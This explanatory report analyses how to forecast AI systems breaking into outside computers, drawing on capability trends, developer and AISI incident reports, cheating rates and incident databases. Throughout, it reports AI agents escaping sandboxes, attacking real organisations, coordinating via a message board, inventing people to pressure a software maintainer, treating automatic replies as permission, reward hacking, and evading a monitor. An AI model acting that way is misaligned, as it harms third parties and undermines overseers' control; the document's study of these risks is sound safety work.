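The Last Ones is a single task, so it cannot show how the length of the tasks that models can complete has grown. To measure that, AISI estimates a model's cyber time horizon, which is the length of hacking task the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 80%. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI uses a set of narrow, self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a web application. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then estimates the time horizon from the model's success rates on the whole set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an estimated 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

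In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* called that figure an upper bound on the doubling time, and said the length of tasks that models complete half the time had risen from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In February 2026, AISI shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, based on growth since late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied. AISI said it was unclear whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

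The change from 8 to 4.7 months may come partly from the starting date, because the first figure seems to include the slower progress of 2023 and 2024. But progress was similarly fast on the software tasks used by METR, a research non-profit, which overlap with hacking but are broader. AISI calculated from METR's results that the time horizon on those tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

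The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) suggested slower progress. Published in February, it said that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Tripling in a year means doubling every 7.6 months.

By May, AISI's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. Only six of them take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The results showed that the horizon had become very long, but not whether it was 12 hours or 50.

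Because of the token limit, these horizons underestimate what the models can do. AISI set the limit because success rates without it are so high that no horizon can be calculated. AISI allowed 40 times as many tokens on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when the tokens ran out. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher performance when given large budgets, so a test with a fixed small budget may understate their ability more with each generation. This matters for the July breach because OpenAI gave some of the agents far more reasoning tokens than its products allow, to measure their maximum ability.

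### Projecting a date

Suppose a reader decided that a serious break-in would need a 20-hour horizon, the human time for The Last Ones, and wanted to know when models would get there. If the horizon is L₀ now and doubles every D months, the wait until it reaches L is

months = D × log₂(L / L₀).

Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes at the end of September 2025 to 20 hours is a 75-fold increase, or about 6.2 doublings. That takes 50 months if the doubling time is eight months, and 29 months if it is 4.7.

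| Required horizon | Doublings | Date if doubling takes 8 months | Date if doubling takes 4.7 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4.9 | January 2029 | End of August 2027 | 16 months |
| 20 hours | 6.2 | November 2029 | March 2028 | 21 months |
| 40 hours | 7.2 | July 2030 | July 2028 | 24 months |

Replacing AISI's November estimate with its February one would have brought the 20-hour date forward by almost two years, on three months of new evidence. The date is less sensitive to the required length than to the doubling time. Raising the required length from 20 hours to 40 delays the date by one doubling, whereas any error in the doubling time is multiplied by six.

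The eight-hour row allows a fair check because Mythos Preview was given the same tasks under the same token limit. By May 2026 it had completed every task of that length, which suggests that its horizon had passed eight hours about 15 months earlier than the faster trend predicted and more than two and a half years earlier than the slower one did. Sonnet 4.5 may have been a little behind the best models of its time, which would make the starting point too low. But even with a starting point twice as high, the faster trend's date would have been about a year late.

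AISI had tested how much its February estimate depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which puts the 20-hour date between November 2027 and May 2028. The range is narrow because the old models fit one curve well, but this test can't show whether the next model will stay on that curve.

The 20-hour row is harder to check. Mythos Preview finished a 20-hour attack in April 2026, nearly two years before the earlier of the two dates, but with a far larger token budget and a 30% success rate instead of 80%. Strictly speaking, this did not refute the projection, but it showed that an 80% success rate was the wrong threshold to use, because an attacker with enough computing power doesn't need to succeed four times in five.

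### From ability to an incident

A date for an ability is not a date for an incident. The expected number of break-ins over some period is roughly

opportunities × share in which the AI system tries × share of attempts that succeed.

The expected number of break-ins depends on how often a system has some possible route to an outside computer, how often it tries to break in, and how often it succeeds. Tests of hacking ability mainly help estimate the success rate. If that rate rises from 1% of attempts to 50% and nothing else changes, the expected number of break-ins rises fiftyfold, but that could mean from 0.001 to 0.05 or from 1 to 50. Ability is necessary for an incident but not sufficient, because the number stays at zero if no system ever tries.

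In its test, AISI supplied the other two factors by telling Mythos Preview to attack and giving it access to the network. In July, OpenAI's agents had not been told to attack Hugging Face and had no direct access to the internet.

The motive for the attack came partly from tasks that the agents could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the breach. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the improvised message board they used during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. These failures gave the agents a reason to look for answers elsewhere, even though a reader of test scores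 would normally take a failed task as a sign of safety, since it marks something the model cannot do.

The same model can also behave differently depending on the instructions and software it runs with. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, and it called some of these experiments preliminary. But if the figure is even roughly right, two companies could run equally capable models and face very different risks.

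Nobody could have identified the victim from the tests either, or predicted from a score on The Last Ones that agents stuck on ExploitGym would look for answers at Hugging Face.

### Earlier models that gave up

People who expect an incident once AI reaches a certain ability assume that it cannot happen before then and is only a matter of time afterward. OpenAI has described a case that seems to fit, in which a newer model got past an obstacle that had made earlier models give up.

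OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an episode separate from the Hugging Face attack. The two are easy to confuse because OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the day before it announced that its models were behind the breach. OpenAI had asked a model built to work for very long periods to improve the training of a small language model. The model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat. But it also came across the public project's instructions, which ask people to submit results on the code-sharing site GitHub, and it followed those.

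The model's sandbox (a closed computing environment meant to isolate the system being tested) blocked access to GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and submitted the results. OpenAI wrote that earlier models were less persistent, found no weakness and gave up on that part of the task.

This is evidence of some kind of threshold, but not clearly one of hacking skill. The earlier models may have lacked skill, persistence or both, because a model that stops after a few minutes gives no evidence of what it could have found in an hour. OpenAI did not say how many models it had compared or how often each had tried. It did say more generally that previous models would stop and return to the user when they ran into such limits, which suggests that they lacked persistence.

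That weakens the threshold argument, because a developer can deliberately train a model to be more persistent. OpenAI trained an unreleased model to work persistently and to collaborate with other agents, and that model drove the Hugging Face attack. The hazard rate can therefore jump between two models with similar scores on short hacking tasks.

Outsiders could partly foresee this, because Mythos Preview's steady progress up to 100 million tokens showed that it could use long effort productively. But they could not see that a model would spend such effort on getting out of its sandbox. OpenAI knew this from its own monitoring. It had paused the model, rebuilt the safeguards and restored access several weeks before it published the account. That internal monitoring provided the most useful early warning, as the company's usual pre-release tests had missed the behavior.

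### Undefended networks

AISI's test networks have no security staff and lack common defensive tools, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The six completions in ten attempts therefore don't measure the chance of breaking into a well-defended organisation such as a bank. AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it has since been building tests with active defences.

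But many real networks are poorly defended. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The institute thought its own systems might have gaps too, and its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using AI models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its cloud platform.

Hugging Face seems to lie somewhere in between. OpenAI said that its agents had shown they could attack "hardened production environments". The number of unknown flaws supports this, since Epoch AI counted at least three across the two companies' systems. On the other side, the agents also used passwords and access keys that people had left exposed on the public internet. And in late June, when an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in an ExploitGym run, they decided that the run did not need to stop. An alarm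 that stops nobody leaves an attacker about as free as on AISI's network. (OpenAI also looks better if the defences its agents beat were strong.)

The objection is strongest against forecasts about particular victims. A forecast of an attack on a power grid, for example, depends on how good that grid's defences are. The objection is weaker against a forecast that some AI system will break into some outside computer, because only one of millions of potential targets has to be poorly defended.

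### How specific a forecast the tests support

Capability tests support the broadest claim about the July breach, that an AI system would break into a computer nobody had told it to break into. By May 2026, nobody could reasonably dismiss that claim on the ground that AI lacked the skill. In November 2025, Metaculus users' forecasts had implied about a 12% chance of this happening by mid-July. A forecaster who agreed with them should have raised that figure in April. The tests do not show by how much, because they do not measure how often models attempt such break-ins.

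The test scores also give some information about who would be involved. According to AISI, in mid-2026 the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, trailed the leading models by four to seven months in hacking ability. Because only a few companies controlled the strongest models, an early incident at this level was likely to involve a system that one of them was running or supplying. This partly supports the narrower claim about a laboratory's agents. The scores did not indicate that the agents would be taking a test at the time, or that they would attack in order to cheat on it.

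The test results came too late to give much warning. AISI reported the first complete takeover about three months before the attack on Hugging Face, which is enough time to tighten a sandbox but not to rebuild a company's security. The results gave hardly any notice of the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins, which occurred in tests going back to April.

The trends can support a forecast of when models will reach a given ability. For instance, if the gap of four to seven months holds, open-weight models should match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Epoch AI cautioned that such estimates are doubtful because Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol made such a large jump. Even if the forecast is right, it will only show when many more people could run such an attack. The date of the next attack will still depend on what those people and their agents choose to do.

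## What tests of misbehaviour showed, and how rare acts add up

Forecasting break-ins requires an estimate of how often AI systems attempt them, as well as the success rate from tests of hacking ability. On some simulated networks, that success rate is already close to 100%. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had taken over a hardened network in every run it completed. Once almost every attempt succeeds, more skill hardly changes the forecast, which then depends mainly on how often the system tries.

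Suppose two AI systems are equally skilled, but one tries to break into an outside computer once in a million runs and the other once in ten runs. Over 100,000 runs, the first would make 0.1 attempts on average and the second would make 10,000.

Before July 2026, forecasters had few measurements of this kind, and the public evidence came mostly from small experiments. The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its old test records, and AISI published its figures on cheating five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

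### Experiments before 2026

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language models to beat a strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 often tampered with the game instead of playing it. Two older models tampered only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described cheating in ordinary ability tests. How often OpenAI's o3 cheated depended on the tasks. It cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks but in only 0.7% on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought this was because the model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

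Critics objected to how researchers set up and described such experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on "scheming" AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. It criticises the AI research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and too readily attributing human motives to models. Another objection is that a researcher who gives a model a goal, an obstacle and a way to cheat has designed the test to encourage cheating.

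These are good reasons not to treat a rate from such a test as a forecast, but weaker reasons to doubt that a model would ever misbehave outside a test, since real work also contains obstacles and ways round them. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI had by December 2025 seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and none of the models it tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. A month later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's computer during one of Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic did not find out until August.

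### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The three break-ins it found involved six runs, four of which affected the same organization, according to Anthropic's report, as quoted on Willison's blog (2026). Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500.

In every case, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, and a configuration error had left an internet connection open.

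In August, Anthropic found that its search had missed a set of transcripts. One of these contained the January break-in, which brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Those transcripts include a great many records of training and unrelated tests, most of which probably gave Claude no way to reach an outside computer. Dividing seven by 481 million, which gives about one in 69 million, would therefore probably understate how often such incidents happen when Claude can reach one.

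The January case also means that the first known break-in happened before April, the date Anthropic first reported. In late November 2025, Metaculus forecasts of the date of such an event implied only about a 4% chance that it would happen by the end of January.

A count of incidents also depends on the tool used to find them. Anthropic tried one of its automated monitors on the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. It is somewhat reassuring that the wider search found all four known incidents again, but nobody can test it on incidents that remain unknown.

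Anthropic has also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of the exercise. By September it thought Claude had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and had also been reckless. Closing the open connection would bring the hazard close to zero if that connection was the only cause, but if recklessness contributed, a forecast also has to allow for similar acts wherever an agent has another route out.

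Replays of the incidents support both explanations to some extent. When Anthropic restarted Claude Opus 4.7 at points in its attack, the model continued to engage the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, and a direct prohibition in the user's instructions reduced it to zero. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. It continued when Anthropic made the outside systems look more real, and stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

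### Ten runs in 122

AISI had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks, using 122 runs by seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organizations, in 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%). In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

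The average of 8.2% doesn't describe any of the models very well. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

The set-up made misbehaviour more likely, because in a number of runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that could be attacked and named several systems as out of scope, but never explained how the agents could use the internet. But AISI saw some agents behave the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

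AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, partly because they counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude got into an organization's systems. AISI also counted failed attempts, so its rate would have been lower, perhaps much lower, if it had counted only successful break-ins. AISI also deliberately gave its agents a working connection, whereas Claude was supposed to have none in Anthropic's tests. An average of the two rates would not describe either situation.

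### What simulations add

After its July incident, AISI built a simulation so that it could repeat a dangerous situation without endangering anyone. It tested GPT-6 Astra there before the model's release, again with the classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. Such an attack plants harmful code in software that other people install. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

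Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol, although other numbers would fit too. If each model had 48 runs, luck is unlikely to explain the gap between Astra and Sol, but it could plausibly explain the gap between Sol and GPT-5.5. If those two models were equally likely to attack, Sol would make all three attacks about 12% of the time.

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its own judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked targets on the simulated internet. The main weakness of the result is that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and changed its behaviour.

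OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. In one test, quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks like those its staff give its coding agent, and flagged Astra about half as often as Sol. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the comparison, but both sets of results could be right. Astra may stay within bounds more reliably in everyday work, yet go further than Sol when it has a hard hacking task and finds a way to attack someone else.

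The ranking of models in Anthropic's simulations also depended heavily on the task. In a hacking exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Anthropic recorded a severely harmful act in 82% of runs by Mythos 5, 33% by its successor Mythos 5.1 and 27% by Claude Sonnet 4.6. When it tested how often models would try to leave a sandbox to finish other kinds of work, Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, 70%, and Mythos 5.1 never tried. Anthropic warned against taking the rates at face value, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models could often tell that the situation was fake.

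AISI measured a milder kind of misbehaviour, cheating in its hacking tests, which it defined as taking actions outside a test's scope. Every model it checked attempted to cheat. The Decoder reported rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated. CyberScoop pointed out that the problem could get worse even if the rate stayed the same, because newer models may cheat more effectively. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at similar rates, 11.4% and 12.6%, but only Sol completed any of the simulated supply-chain attacks.

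| Measurement | Conditions | Act counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, review of past tests | Internet supposedly closed | Access to a real organization | 0.004% |
| The Decoder, on AISI's cheating study | Hacking tests | Any out-of-scope action | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| AISI, July incident | Internet open, classifiers off | Unsanctioned action against real people or organizations | 8.2% |
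| Help Net Security, on AISI's test of Astra | Simulated internet, classifiers off | Complete supply-chain attack | 29.2% |
| Anthropic, simulated exercise, Mythos 5 | No solution within bounds, tester provoking the model | Severely harmful act | 82% |

These rates follow no steady trend, so no one can extend them the way AISI extended the time horizon. They rose from GPT-5.5 to Astra in AISI's simulation, but fell from Sol to Astra in OpenAI's tests and from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's. A developer can also change them on purpose. Anthropic believes Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly partly because it left out some of its alignment training, which teaches a model to respect limits.

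### How rare acts add up

An act that almost never happens in a single run can become almost certain over many runs. If each run has the same probability p of an unauthorized act, and the runs are independent, the probability of avoiding one in all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Runs | Expected number, at 1 in 23,500 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
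| 1,000 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 35% |
| 100,000 | 4.3 | 99% |

At least one such act becomes 95% likely after about 70,000 runs at Anthropic's rate, or about 35 runs at AISI's rate of 8.2%. A laboratory that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should therefore expect some misbehaviour even from a model that behaves well 99.99% of the time.

The 35% in the table is less precise than it looks because it is based on only six events. If those events were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 in 64,000 and 1 in 11,000, which would make the chance of at least one event in 10,000 runs 14% to 60%. But four of the six came from repeats of one test and involved attacks on the same company. If those four count as one event, the total falls to three and the range becomes 4% to 46%.

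### Why the formula misleads

All of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by one outside partner, and the same kind of configuration error left internet access open in each. Such an error can expose many runs at once, so the runs are not independent.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a test set-up has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious fault, and that a run in a faulty set-up has a 4.3% chance of ending in a break-in. The average rate is then again about 1 in 23,500, and 100,000 runs produce 4.3 break-ins on average. The chance of at least one depends on how many set-ups the runs share:

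| How the 100,000 runs are divided | Chance of at least one break-in | Average number if any occur |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 99% | 4 |
| 1,000 set-ups with 100 runs each | 63% | 7 |
| 10 set-ups with 10,000 runs each | 1% | about 430 |
| One set-up for all runs | 0.1% | about 4,300 |

Shared faults make quiet years more likely but bad years much worse. They also make a good record less reassuring, because a company that has done 100,000 clean runs in one set-up has learned a lot about that set-up but very little about the next one it builds.

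Agents can also influence one another. In AISI's July tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse what it had left behind. Later agents found and used this material. Claude Opus 4.7 came across user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left on the company's system. Once one agent has misbehaved, the probability that the next one will may therefore be much higher than p. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a message board, so treating them as independent would have badly underestimated the chance of a large attack.

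The formula also assumes that p is the same in every run. A company that does 100,000 runs a year at Anthropic's average rate would expect about four break-ins. If it did 100 more runs under AISI's July conditions, and 8.2% of those led to unsanctioned acts, it would expect about eight more incidents. About 0.1% of the runs would then produce about two thirds of the incidents. A forecaster estimating next year's total should therefore find out how many runs will combine a hard task, an open connection and weak filters, which matters much more than the average rate across the other runs.

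Even a small accident can create such conditions. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken its own target, which made its task impossible. It tried to abandon the exercise, but Anthropic had misconfigured the command for that. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it attacked somebody else's machine.

### When a test finds nothing

A test in which no model misbehaves still leaves room for a rate above zero. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how much room. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no event in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

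p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a test of n runs would produce at least one event more than 95% of the time. So after a test with no events, 3/n is a reasonable upper bound on the rate, but not a best guess, because the true rate may be far lower.

The five models that stayed within bounds in AISI's July tests made 44 runs between them, so their true rate of going out of bounds could still have been as high as 3/44, or about 7%. That is more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's observed rate, so the tests do not show that these models were safer than Sol. If GPT-5.5 really made 48 runs in the later simulation without going out of bounds, its true rate there could still have been as high as about 6%, roughly the same as Sol's.

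A test would need about 70,000 runs without a break-in to show with 95% confidence that a model breaks into real organizations less than once in 23,500 runs, which was Anthropic's rate. Even a simulation of 54,000 tasks, the size of OpenAI's, would have a 10% chance of showing no break-ins at that rate. A test of 1,000 runs, which is larger than most published tests of this sort, could show with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%, even if it found no break-ins. That could still mean as many as 3,000 break-ins over a million runs in real use.

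Like the formula above, the rule assumes that runs are independent and that the test resembles real use. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, the bound applies only to its behaviour when it has that suspicion. A clean result is also limited to the models tested. In Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the production models tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for reward did so in 38% of runs. The clean results therefore don't show how a future model would behave if its training accidentally rewarded cheating.

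### Forecasting from the worst cases

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues proposed a method that gets more information from a small test than the rule of three, which uses only whether an event happened. Their method uses how close each prompt came to producing the event. It relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

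It works like this:

1. Collect a sample of prompts similar to those the model will receive in use.
2. For each prompt, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can do this by sampling many answers, or by calculating how probable the model makes one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises and spreads out the very small values.
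4. Take the prompts with the highest scores and plot the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each score. For many distributions, the theory predicts that these points lie close to a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n should exceed. Converted back into a probability, this is a forecast for the worst of n prompts.

In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has at least a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a one in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability goes from −6 to −4 between these two points, so its size shrinks by a third. On the straight line in step 4, it shrinks by a third of its current size each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

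| Number of prompts | Probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A tester who tried 1,000 of these prompts once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The method would still predict that a million prompts probably include one that triggers the behaviour about once in every 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested this by fitting the line on a small set of prompts and comparing the forecast with measurements on a much larger one. The behaviours included giving dangerous chemical information and choosing actions that would give the model more power. The forecasts held up over up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and most of those about misuse came within a factor of ten of the measured risk. A tenfold error is large, but such a forecast is useful when the alternative is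 a bound from the rule of three that may be thousands of times too high.

The method is harder to apply to agents. A chatbot's answer takes seconds to repeat, but the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Replaying only the decisive moments is quicker. In one incident, an internal Anthropic model stopped its attack as soon as it realized that the target was real. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the same model stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour in the original run was not typical.

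Later researchers have put more effort into finding the dangerous prompts. Transluce, a research laboratory, trained a model to search for natural-looking prompts that bring out a rare behaviour, and used the results to estimate a minimum for how often the behaviour occurs (*Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, 2025). AISI and Anthropic have since done a similar kind of search by building simulations around known incidents.

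The assumption that the sample resembles real use is the one most likely to fail. Extrapolating from the sample can predict a worse example of the situations in it, but not a new kind of situation. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within bounds. More prompts of the kinds already tested would not have filled that gap. Help Net Security quoted AISI as saying that how to detect failures no earlier model has shown is "an urgent and open technical question".

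## What counts of past incidents can support

A forecaster can also start from past incidents. Insurers predict next year's car crashes from last year's without knowing how any driver thinks. If AI incidents had reliable base rates, forecasters could predict them in the same way, without knowing how skilled each model is or how often it misbehaves. Several organisations now collect AI incidents, but their totals range from 30 to about 19,000, and none is a rate.

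### How the collections are built

The AI Incident Database relies on people who send in reports, mostly news articles. Human editors group the reports about one event under a single numbered incident, which can be an alleged harm or a near harm. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, or about four reports per incident. By the end of July, incident numbers had reached 1618 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions, and that most of them submit articles they happen to read.

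The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automated monitor, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service groups articles about the same event. Language models then classify the event as an incident, a hazard or neither, write a summary, and check whether the monitor already includes it. An incident has led to harm, such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights, while a hazard could plausibly lead to such harm.

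Both categories are very broad. In October 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a plan by Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as an incident and a Goldman Sachs forecast of job losses as a hazard. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Quoting the combined total as the number of incidents would have overstated it by 58%.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's cases by cause, type of harm and legal risk level, and adds no cases of its own. An older edition put 35% of the cases in the high-risk class of the European Union's AI Act, while a newer one puts 26% there, though the two editions may cover different sets of incidents. Both class only 2% of incidents as happening before a system's release, so the data include few laboratory accidents like the July breach.

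Three smaller collections focus on agents or on AI systems that act against people's wishes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on three models and three from OpenAI's publications, which may only mean that Anthropic published more. METR also found over 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but listed only the 18 cases it thought most interesting, so no one can calculate a rate from the list.

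*Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reported that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted databases, break-ins and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has reported a fivefold rise in incidents related to scheming, in which an AI system seems to pursue an aim covertly.

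| Collection | What it counts | Total | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms | Numbered up to 1618 | July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | About 19,051 | November 2026 |
| METR | Agents acting against users' intentions | 44 | June 2026 |
| Vienna database | Incidents involving autonomous agents | 30 | October 2026 |

### What counts as one incident

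Definitions differ on whether harm has to have happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The European Union's "serious incident" requires actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, injury or catastrophe, with an exception for a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring and so materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would probably have to meet that exception to count in California, but the AI Incident Database could easily accept it.

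Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. Mawson reported that OpenAI had disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. If the Vienna database counted each case separately, its total would rise from 30 to more than 80.

The July breach was a single episode, and the AI Incident Database (2026) records it as one incident with 12 reports. At least eleven entries in the OECD monitor mention it. The first, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), appeared on 21 July. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), which appeared on 25 July, dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), which appeared on 26 July, dates it to 22 July, which is after OpenAI had admitted to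 it.

Some later entries report something new. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) covers a second victim, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) is mainly about agents that took over a programming site. But OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) is about the company's response. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. A story that stays in the news for weeks can therefore produce repeated entries.

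Mengesha and colleagues encountered the same problem with chatbots and self-harm. They searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The almost tenfold increase shrank to a threefold one, based on so few cases that it could easily be due to chance.

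### Why a rising count is not yet a rising rate

Even a collection without duplicates mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded.

Suppose use of a technology doubles, the average number of harms per use falls by 25%, and the share of harms recorded in a database rises from 10% to 15%. The number of recorded incidents then grows by a factor of 2 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 2.25, even though the technology has become safer to use.

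Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI-related incidents in the AI Incident Database had risen 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. That count isn't adjusted for how much people used AI. According to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected, ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 300 million a year later. If we take ChatGPT's users as the measure of use, incidents per user fell by about 30% in 2024. This calculation is very crude, because the number of ChatGPT users has little to do with car crashes or with deepfakes made using other tools. But for most kinds of AI incident, nobody publishes a better measure of use.

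The database's recent growth has the same weakness:

| Period | New incident numbers |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
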